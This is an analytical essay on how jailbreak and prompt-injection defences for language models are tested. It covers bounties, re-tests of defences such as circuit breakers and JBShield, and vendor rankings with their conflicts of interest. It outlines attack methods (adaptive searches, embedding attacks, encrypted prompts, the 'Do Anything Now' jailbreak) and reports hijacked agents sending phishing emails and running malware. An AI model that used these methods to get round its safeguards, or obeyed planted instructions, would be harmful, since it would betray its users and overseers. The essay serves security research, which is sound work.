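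His second objection was that nobody controls the analysis. He asked whether ten people who each work 100 hours add up to 1,000 hours of analysis, since they may all try the same things. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each in the private challenge and about 11 in the demonstration. In the later tests, the four jailbreaks that got answers to every question from the older design took an average of 27 hours each, and the one that did so against the single classifier took 100. So even when participants spend several thousand hours in total, very few of them may have kept going long enough to succeed.

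Schneier also thought the prizes were too small. He valued a competent analyst's time at $125 an hour, and contestants had no guarantee of payment. Anthropic's payouts come to about $20 an hour for the private challenge and $15 for the demonstration. *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), a reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, added that a successful attacker may say nothing until the product ships, when the method will be worth more than the prize.

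The case for prizes is that they attract skilled people whom a company wouldn't otherwise reach. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* argues that outside researchers help find elusive problems, though HackerOne makes its money from such programmes. Schneier himself made exceptions for contests on problems that researchers already found interesting, such as the RSA company's code-breaking challenges. He also offered $10,000 for the best criticism of his own cipher, Twofish, without defining in advance what a winning attack had to achieve. Jailbreaking has many enthusiasts, and participants broke through the demonstration's safeguards within days of Anthropic offering money. They might have succeeded with the extra time alone, but either way Anthropic learned about a real weakness before it relied on the system.

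Prize challenges are therefore much better at finding flaws than at showing that there are none. A claimed prize proves that an attack exists. If nobody wins, that suggests people like the entrants would need more time, skill or money than they spent, but it is weak evidence about anyone better equipped. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that paid entrants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without finding a jailbreak that answered every question. Experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks in the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

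### The 2026 bounties

OpenAI's challenges use the same all-or-nothing goal. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 for doing it with several. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, from April 2026, cut the questions to five and listed no fixed prize for using several prompts. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

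Entrants have to apply, and those whom OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement. Under the April terms, the agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". That includes findings of any kind, not just working attacks on biological safeguards, which there is good reason to keep secret. A winner couldn't announce the win without permission, and an entrant couldn't publicly complain that the judging was unfair. OpenAI's July announcement doesn't report how many people took part or whether anyone won, so the higher reward might mean that the old one attracted too little effort or that it worked well.

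Anthropic's main public bug bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic asks people to report them by email. For the software flaws that the bounty covers, the company supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. A separate HackerOne programme, announced on 30 June, invites security researchers to submit ways of getting Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The announcement doesn't list a reward or any rules on publication.

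Anthropic opened that programme after a dispute in which the definition of a universal jailbreak had large consequences. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted foreign access to the model because of a reported bypass, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users until 1 July. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the bypass "narrow" and "non-universal", and reported that no testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had yet found a universal jailbreak. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that people had got round the model's restrictions. Both descriptions can be right, because a model can have many narrow weaknesses and no known universal one.

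In July Anthropic proposed a severity scale that treats breadth as a matter of degree. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. This partly meets Willison's objection, since a jailbreak that isn't universal can now score highly. Anthropic drafted the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell AI models or access to them.

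### Who controlled the tests

| Question | Anthropic's 2025 results | OpenAI's 2026 bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who chose the attacks and targets? | Entrants chose the attacks; Anthropic chose the model, the questions and the definition of a win | Entrants choose the attacks; OpenAI chooses the rest |
| Who controlled publication? | Anthropic, which published participation, estimated hours and results | OpenAI, with a nondisclosure agreement for entrants |
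| What access did testers have? | Use of the guarded model, with feedback on their answers | Use of the guarded model, for approved applicants |
| Can others repeat the test? | No, because the tested versions are no longer available | Outsiders can attack the public models, but can't check the bounty's results |

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whether anyone has won their prizes, and each benefits if no one does. Anthropic has been fairly open about its judging. It named the people who beat its demonstration, explained why it considered only one method universal, and paid the others anyway. OpenAI could publish the number of entrants, the hours they spent and the best partial score without revealing any prompts.

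## Published defences that other researchers tested again

When researchers publish a defence with its code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can attack it however they like, whereas the sponsor of a prize challenge sets the rules. Several well-known defences have done badly when tested without such rules, including one from the people behind Gray Swan.

### Circuit breakers

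A model trained to refuse can still write a harmful answer if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the answer itself. Their method trains the model to scramble the patterns of internal activity characteristic of harmful text, so that it breaks off or produces nonsense. They argued that it wouldn't matter which attack was used, because the patterns behind the harmful answer would be the same.

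The training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let *h* be the internal activity of the original and *h′* that of the model in training. The method minimises two quantities:

On harmful text: max(0, cos(*h*, *h′*))

On harmless text: ‖*h* − *h′*‖

The first quantity reaches zero when the new activity is at right angles to the old and so no longer points even partly in the harmful direction. The second stays small as long as the model handles ordinary text as it did before. Training starts with all the weight on the first and ends with equal weight on both.

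Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, with almost no loss of general ability. For Cygnet, a closed Gray Swan model that combined circuit breakers with related methods, the attack success rate was zero on nine of the ten tests. Nine of the paper's ten authors listed Gray Swan as an affiliation, so a good result also promoted the company's model.

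Cygnet scored above zero on only one test, an embedding attack. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it, and this attack adjusts those numbers directly instead of changing the words. Zou and colleagues called this an unrealistically strong threat. They released two circuit-breaker models and reported attack success rates of 15.7% against the one built on Mistral 7B and 9.6% against the one built on Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to the attack, and it then succeeded 100% of the time against both models.

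Nobody can run an embedding attack through a chat window, and Schwinn and Geisler acknowledged that it isn't realistic for closed models. Its success may not reveal a weakness specific to circuit breakers, since *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeed, whatever the defence. The re-test is more damaging to the original evaluation than to circuit breakers. If a well-tuned embedding attack nearly always works, the original evaluation's 9.6% success rate suggests that its attack was badly tuned.

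Other outsiders found problems that matter more to ordinary users. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post from July 2024, reports that refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4% to 38.5% on one benchmark. Zou and colleagues had measured usefulness mainly with general tests of knowledge and conversation, which can miss an increase in such refusals.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red teamers from the data company Scale AI try to break Cygnet through conversation. Up to three people attempted each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes each, and they succeeded on 70.4%. Every automated text attack in the original paper had failed. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the set-ups differed and people could build up an attack over several turns. Scale AI sells red teaming, so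 it benefits from showing that people find what software misses. But the ranking of the defences also changed, as Cygnet had looked stronger than the plain circuit-breaker model in automated tests but was easier for the red teamers to break.

Zou and colleagues still published their circuit-breaking paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, after the July re-test. Researchers have since adapted the method to keep a model's hidden abilities locked, and *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that this version withstood the fixed interventions tested. But circuit breaking failed again as a jailbreak defence in 2025, this time against attacks written in ordinary text.

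### Twelve defences in one paper

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated adaptive attackers got past circuit breakers 100% of the time and past RPO, which adds a protective prompt, 98% of the time. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case. So did Data Sentinel, a detector whose developers had reported that it missed almost nothing. The attack success rate against Meta's SecAlign model, which also did badly in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

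Nasr and colleagues tested the other seven defences with a static attack and an adaptive one on the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the public benchmark that Meta used for LlamaFirewall. The adaptive attacker had up to 800 tries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
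| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

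The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so anyone could have added a useless filter to that model, run the static test and reported perfect protection.

A few defences did help. PIGuard lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on every model, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed by about half. Spotlighting lowered the rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without making the model less useful, but had almost no effect on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues write that defences of this type offer no improvement over an undefended model. The drop on GPT-5 Mini is unlikely to be due to the choice of the 80 scenarios, but it could reflect chance in the attack search, which ran only once per scenario and gives results that vary a lot between runs.

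Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, and they beat every challenge. An automated search attacked 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on each. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario that the search attempted once. Only one of the three people who tried all 29 did better than the search.

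MELON was the only defence that clearly made the contest harder. It lowered the share of successful submissions in five of six model settings, including a drop from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking on. The share rose in four of the six settings with Spotlighting. These rates are rough because the contest tried each defence on a single scenario, and participants may have reused attacks that had already worked on the undefended version.

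### Who wrote the paper, and what it left out

Nine of the 14 authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies sell models trained to resist attacks, which compete with add-on filters, so they could benefit from a finding that add-ons fail. But the choice of targets suggests that this interest didn't decide the results, because some of the defences tested had links to the authors or their employers. Model Armor is a Google product, and six of the authors worked for Google DeepMind. One author had helped develop StruQ, and another had written the guide to prompt sandwiching that the paper cites. The paper by Nasr and colleagues was later accepted at USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

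The omissions are more concerning. No Claude model appears in the table or the contest, although one of the two lead proposers works for Anthropic. The contest's "10 different models" are six models at different settings.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues skipped defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside material. The best known of these, CaMeL, has five authors in common with the paper. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios. That is a sound reason for leaving them out, and the researchers point out that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks and make agents less useful. But the finding that all twelve defences failed applies only to defences that this kind of attack could in principle beat, and the twelve did not include the most promising candidates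 for a defence that holds up. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing defences that plan first on tasks where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads.

### JBShield

JBShield, a more recent defence, shows how much a result can depend on the attacker's persistence. It checks a model's internal activity for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak attempt, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its developers tested it against attacks designed with the defence in mind, as critics of static tests ask, and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B.

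In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built three attacks on JBShield. The first aimed only at making the model comply. It succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, and if they had stopped there, they would have concluded that JBShield was fairly robust. The second targeted only the detector and reached a 50% success rate. The third combined both aims and reached 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the full system, which also steers the model's activity after detection.

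The rates leave out prompts for which the software failed to produce an attack. In the strongest setting, it produced 88 attacks for 100 prompts. Counting the other 12 prompts as failures lowers the success rates from 53.4% to about 47% and from 30.7% to about 27%.

Derya and Sunar then propose their own defence, which looks for inconsistencies across several layers of the model. They attacked it with full knowledge of how it works and report a success rate of 7%, with 13 times the computation. This is a better test than most, but no other researchers have tested the 7% yet, as was once true of JBShield's 0%. The attacker had at most 600 steps per prompt and used 514 on average, so more steps might have raised the success rate. The new defence also caught fewer attacks than JBShield in three of nine standard categories.

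### Why authors overrate their own defences

Published defences can look stronger than they are, partly because researchers usually test them with fixed attacks that worked well on earlier models. The best attack on an undefended model may be a poor choice against a defended one. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same defence looked useful or nearly useless depending on how the attacks were chosen. The experiment used nine attacks for each harmful behaviour and scored risk from 0 to 1. On Google's Gemma 3, the attacks that were strongest without the defence scored 0.97 before it was added and 0.57 after. Attacks chosen from the same nine with the defence in mind scored 0.91 before and 0.87 after.

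Even researchers who try to test adaptively often stop too soon. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences, mostly for image classifiers, from leading machine learning conferences. The developers of those defences had tried adaptive tests too. *On Adaptive Attacks* concludes that such attacks can't be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. The automated searches of 2025 have weakened the claim about automation, though people still did better than the searches.

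Small samples can also hide a weakness, as they could in the Auto Mode test. *False Floors* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 130 runs under each of four protective settings, but only ten informative runs remained after the researchers matched the conditions of the undefended comparison. With so few runs, the true attack success rate could be as high as 31%.

Researchers also tend to stop testing a new defence when the results look good, because breaking it would leave them without a paper to submit. Suppose they try 20 defences, none of which works, and their usual test misses the weakness one time in ten. On average, two of the defences will look strong, and researchers will write up those two without being dishonest. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame a decade of slow progress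 on research that pursued target metrics and neglected rigorous evaluation. Later tests showed that most of the resulting defences were flawed.

### Do the re-tests give attackers too much?

Defenders can reply that real criminals don't have a model's weights, a filter's confidence scores or unlimited computing power. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, but a company deciding what to install may also care a great deal about how many resources an attacker needs to break it.

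Computing power matters less than the reply suggests. The median successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 tries with no defence and 14 with Spotlighting. PIGuard raised the median to 46, a real increase, but the attack was still inexpensive. Inside knowledge made a moderate difference in the one case where Nasr and colleagues measured it. On a Llama model, attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

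The objection about access is stronger. Someone who plants instructions in an email doesn't see how the recipient's agent responds, whereas the automated attacker saw every response. A criminal can buy the same product and practise on it, but this is harder if the customer keeps its filter secret. The JBShield attack needs the model's weights and the defence's exact settings. It still worked after Derya and Sunar recalibrated the defence, but they gave the attacker the new settings each time, so we don't know how well it would work if the attacker had to guess them.

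Willison wrote in September 2025 that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter to protect anything valuable. Filters can still be worth using, and Nasr and colleagues themselves consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Which results reach publication

A re-test that fails to break a defence is harder to publish than one that succeeds. It is also harder to interpret, since the attacker may not have tried hard enough. The published re-tests therefore probably exaggerate how often defences fail, and nobody knows how many unsuccessful attempts went unreported. Many other defences have had no outside test at all, so their original results are the only ones available.

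Outside researchers can also test only what they have access to. Gray Swan released the code and weights of its circuit-breaker models, and within weeks two groups had found problems. Schwinn and Geisler thank the developers for their help. Gray Swan kept Cygnet closed, so Li and colleagues could attack it only through the company's paid or public interface and had to quote the original automated results instead of rerunning the tests. Derya and Sunar couldn't repeat the JBShield developers' adaptive test because the paper didn't describe it in enough detail and its code wasn't public. Derya and Sunar promise to release their own code after peer review.

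Some developers of new defences now publish tougher tests from the start. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes an attacker trained separately against each target, and reports both whether the attack succeeds and whether the model still finishes its task. For *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), the researchers reran their attacker against the finished guard. The attack success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for another type.

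## Security vendors that rank models and sell protection

Businesses can buy filters much like the ones Nasr and colleagues broke. Several of the firms that sell filters or testing also publish security scores for other companies' models, which bring them press coverage and customers. Unlike a model's developer, a firm selling protection usually gains when the model looks unsafe, though a flattering score for a famous model can also bring the firm press coverage.

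### DeepSeek R1 and fifty requests

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. On January 31, Cisco, which makes networking equipment and sells security software, published a test of R1's safeguards. The testers came from Robust Intelligence, a security firm Cisco had bought, and from the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. An algorithm then searched for a jailbreak for each request and found one for all 50. Cisco put the total cost at less than $50 but didn't say how many tries the algorithm had.

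Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had "failed every single test" and quoted Cisco's remark that other leading models had shown "at least partial resistance". OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26% of the requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 36% according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But Meta's Llama 3.1 showed hardly any resistance, failing on 48 of the 50 requests (96%), as Futurism noted. If R1 and Llama were equally weak and blocked two requests between them, the same model would block both about half the time, so the test can't show which is weaker.

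Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco's own comparison gives little support for this, because the only other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, did best, while Llama, which wasn't a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. DeepSeek may simply have put little work into safeguards, as one reader argued in a comment on the post.

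Cisco paid for the test and sells AI Defense, a product that uses a similar method, according to the post. The post also recommends that companies use third-party guardrails, meaning filters from an outside supplier. The finding about DeepSeek has still held up. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group that sells no filters, reported in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked without changes.

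Cisco has since been just as harsh on American companies. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Cisco reported attack success rates of 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The two methods ranked the models differently, which is useful to know for anyone who relies on single-prompt scores. But Cisco claims in the report's subtitle that frontier closed models "collapse" under pressure, which is a poor description of the group, since its best model resisted about 92% of the time in conversations.

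### Holistic AI's perfect score

Five weeks after Cisco's post, a British testing and compliance firm called Holistic AI gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a perfect score. Lazzaro (2025), in *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*, reported the result as an exclusive in a Fortune newsletter. In the first of the audit's two parts, Holistic AI tried 37 jailbreak prompts, including well-known ones such as "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to ignore its rules. Claude and OpenAI's o1 blocked all 37, R1 blocked 12, and xAI's Grok-3 blocked one.

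The failure rates look very different from Cisco's:

| Model | Cisco, 50 requests | Holistic AI, 37 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96% | Not tested |
| Claude | 36% (3.5 Sonnet) | 0% (3.7 Sonnet) |
| OpenAI's o1 | 26% (preview version) | 0% (full version) |
| Grok-3 | Not tested | 97% |

The second test used newer versions of Claude and o1, which may explain part of the improvement, but the difference in method probably explains more. Cisco's algorithm searched for an attack that worked on each request, while Holistic AI used a fixed list of known exploits that any developer could have trained its model to refuse. Even for attacks like those on the list, 37 failed attacks in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.8%.

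Since Claude and o1 tied on jailbreaks, the claim that Claude was the most secure model depended on the second part of the audit. Holistic AI put 200 further prompts on sensitive topics to Claude, o1 and R1. It left out Grok-3 because xAI didn't yet offer the API access needed for a test of this size. None of Claude's answers counted as unsafe, compared with 2% of o1's and 11% of R1's. Claude's lead over o1 therefore came from four answers, and a split that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight. Unsafe answers included pseudoscientific health advice and recommendations of risky investments without a disclaimer. These faults can appear when nobody is attacking the model, so they are weak evidence about its security.

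Lazzaro calls the audit independent but doesn't mention who paid for it. Lazzaro does point out that security isn't the same as safety and that Anthropic had just removed some voluntary safety commitments from its website. According to the article's photo caption, the research suggested Claude "cannot be persuaded" to get round its guardrails. But paid entrants in one of Anthropic's own bounties later got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions from the same model, even with classifiers guarding it.

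### What the American government added

CAISI, the US government institute that helped analyse Gray Swan's 2025 contest, published an evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, an updated R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

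CAISI reached much the same conclusion about jailbreaks as Cisco, which had spent $50. Its larger budget mattered more for the tests of agents. CAISI ran the models in a simulated workplace and planted instructions meant to hijack them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models, and some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. Businesses have much more reason to worry about this than about a chatbot answering a forbidden question. CAISI also built private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, so developers couldn't have trained their models on the questions. The 12-fold ratio is still hard for a buyer to use because it doesn't show how often either kind of agent fails.

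CAISI doesn't sell a filter, but it has a different interest. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its listed duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". Politicians have used the work similarly. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, June 2026) linked research on DeepSeek's models to helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

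The presentation reflects this interest. NIST states in one heading that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but its evidence covers only one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini. Tom's Hardware then reported that American models in general cost about 35% less.

The choice of comparison models probably mattered more than the wording. All four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had done best in the earlier tests. Llama 3.1 had performed about as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, and Grok-3 had performed worse than R1 in Holistic AI's. If CAISI had included current models from Meta and xAI, the gap between the countries might have been much smaller. The evaluation is good evidence that DeepSeek's models were weak, but it does little to show that Chinese models are generally weaker than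 American ones.

CAISI later published a result that it would have had no reason to publish if it only wanted to discredit Chinese AI. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of 31 public hijacking attacks had worked on this Chinese model, even though CAISI had chosen the most effective attack for each task. When CAISI's software developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It was also more willing than the American models to answer sensitive questions about biology.

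The comparison still favours the American companies in one respect. CAISI tested their models with the safeguards that the public gets, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any protection that Z.ai adds to its commercial service. That is the right test for a company planning to host the model itself, but it may understate the model's security for a company that would buy access from Z.ai. CAISI warns that its results might not apply to such services.

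### FrontierBreach and the case for high scores

In November 2026, the security company PromptArmor published a ranking, now covering 22 models, based on its benchmark *FrontierBreach*. *FrontierBreach* adds attacks to professional tasks from an existing benchmark, GDPval, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The attacks, modelled on ones the company's researchers have found in real products, include attempts to steal data and install ransomware. PromptArmor advertises that its benchmark has the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider, and that no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

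| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | 72.9% |
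| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% |

PromptArmor's incentive is the reverse of a developer's, and its attack success rate for Opus 5 is higher than Anthropic's, as one would expect. In the chart that Anthropic published in July, attackers with 15 tries succeeded in 2.0% of cases. FrontierBreach's rate is five times as high. Both figures could be right, since PromptArmor used longer tasks and its own attacks, and ran every model at medium reasoning effort. But a company can also raise or lower its number by choosing which scenarios to keep. The choice of attacks matters a lot too, as GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack that CAISI tried but failed 39.0% of the time in FrontierBreach.

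PromptArmor's commercial incentive should also keep its test useful for longer, because it gives the company a reason to replace attacks as soon as they fail. Anthropic's favourite benchmarks, by contrast, keep saturating because developers train their models until the old attacks stop working.

The ranking is less precise than it looks. All 22 rates match whole numbers out of 210, which would fit 42 test cases run five times each. If that was the design, the attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded five times, possibly all in one test case, and PromptArmor's margins of error are too small. For a model that fails half the time, PromptArmor gives a margin of about 7 percentage points either way, but it would be about 15 if the five runs of each case always had the same result. Gemini's advantage over Claude is therefore uncertain, but the gap between either of them and Grok 4.5 is far too large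 to be due to chance.

PromptArmor also shows the results by country. A simple average is 29% for the 14 American models and 41% for the eight Chinese ones, which partly supports the official American account. But the best eight models and the worst two are all American, so a company that followed the senator's advice to avoid Chinese platforms could still have chosen Beam or Grok 4.5. The Chinese models fall between 30.5% and 51.4%, and two of them did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

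Alice, another company selling AI security, reported even worse results, with every frontier model it tested failing in most of its adversarial scenarios. In one scenario, a memo containing a false legal claim led seven of eight models to reveal confidential legal analysis. Two vendors with the same incentive disagree about whether the best models fail rarely or most of the time, which suggests that these rates depend more on the choice of scenarios than on the models.

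### Testing the filters themselves

Vendors test models far more often than outsiders test the filters that vendors recommend. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten filters that anyone can download, most of them from large companies such as Meta, Google, IBM and Nvidia. He gave each filter 1,445 prompts and checked whether it blocked the harmful ones and let the harmless ones through. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on the 145 new ones.

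Young thinks that the filters may have seen the public prompts in training. This is plausible, but there are two other explanations. The new prompts were probably harder, since many presented a harmful request as academic research or ordinary business. The mix of prompts differed too. Harmful requests made up 135 of the 145 new prompts, whereas the public 1,300 seem to include about 500 harmless ones. A filter that never blocked anything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 31 points without any memorising. (The paper's bookkeeping makes this hard to settle, because the sources it lists add up to 1,545 prompts.)

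Whatever the cause, a filter that misses most new attacks offers little protection against people who write their own. The 33.8% figure comes from only 145 prompts, each run once, so it has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is too small to change that conclusion. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, 6.5 points, but it was one of two filters that sometimes wrote the harmful content instead of blocking it.

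SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports a similar, later finding from Adversa, a firm that sells red teaming. Adversa found that filters that scan incoming text can miss instructions hidden by encryption. A buyer can't tell from these results how well a particular commercial filter works, because Young tested free models at their default settings, and a paid product may combine several checks and receive updates more often. Vendors are best placed to publish tests of their products against attackers who adapt to the defenses.

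### OpenAI buys a testing firm

Promptfoo makes software that companies use to attack their own AI applications before release. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 350,000 developers had used it and that it had customers at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, all served by a staff of 23. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company and build its tools into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. The deal had not yet closed. By November, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

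Before the sale, Promptfoo also published security reports on individual models. Its *DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report* rated jailbreaks as a serious concern but found no critical vulnerabilities. CAISI later jailbroke the same model 94% of the time. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, so any new report of this kind is OpenAI's test of its own model or a competitor's.

Promptfoo's founders promised the software would remain open source and keep supporting models from many providers, and the code is still free to use and inspect. This makes crude favouritism unlikely, because a competitor could find it in the code and publicise it. Subtler favouritism would be harder to spot. OpenAI can decide which new attacks Promptfoo's staff develop first, and OpenAI's own safety team could learn about them before anyone else. A model trained on a test's attacks will do well on that test even if nobody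 alters the scores. The free version is also limited to 10,000 probes a month, which suggests part of the system runs on company servers that outsiders can't inspect.

OpenAI is making Promptfoo more of a standard by documenting how developers can move their tests to it from the older Evals product. A business comparing GPT with Claude or Gemini may now be using a tool owned by OpenAI, one of the three suppliers. The business can reduce the risk of bias by adding its own attacks and repeating the comparison with another tool, such as Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute maintains.

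Other companies are buying testing firms too. The security company Zscaler owns SPLX, the software company Anaconda owns Enkrypt AI, and CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Dreadnode. These purchases raise the same conflict as Cisco's, because the tester also sells protection. A developer that buys a tester gains influence over its own grades. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI was in early talks about a second purchase, of Trail of Bits, a respected firm that finds flaws in open-source software.

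### Is the industry worth paying?

Sander Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* makes the harshest case against these vendors. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, an early prompt-injection contest, and co-wrote the paper that broke twelve defences. He describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is partly speculation. A security chief at a large company calls in a vendor, whose software attacks the company's chatbot and gets it to say terrible things. The vendor then offers a filter that it claims will stop nearly all such attacks, and the alarmed customer signs a large contract.

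Schulhoff thinks the automated attacks and the filter that vendors sell are both worthless. Automated attacks work on every model, so the customer learns nothing new from a successful one. The filter is scored on a fixed list of prompts that people wrote to fool other systems, so it will look much better than it is. He also thinks most companies don't need the product. A chatbot with no access to private data can't do much harm, and an agent with access needs tighter permissions more than a filter. He credits vendors with useful work on monitoring and compliance.

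The criticism of static tests is well supported by Young's results and the paper on the twelve defences. Schulhoff's argument from numbers is weaker. He points out that a model can receive more possible prompts than there are atoms in the universe, so a filter that stops 99% of them still lets through an enormous number. But how long it takes to find a working attack matters more than how many exist. Banks benefit from training their clerks even though thieves can choose among countless lies to tell them.

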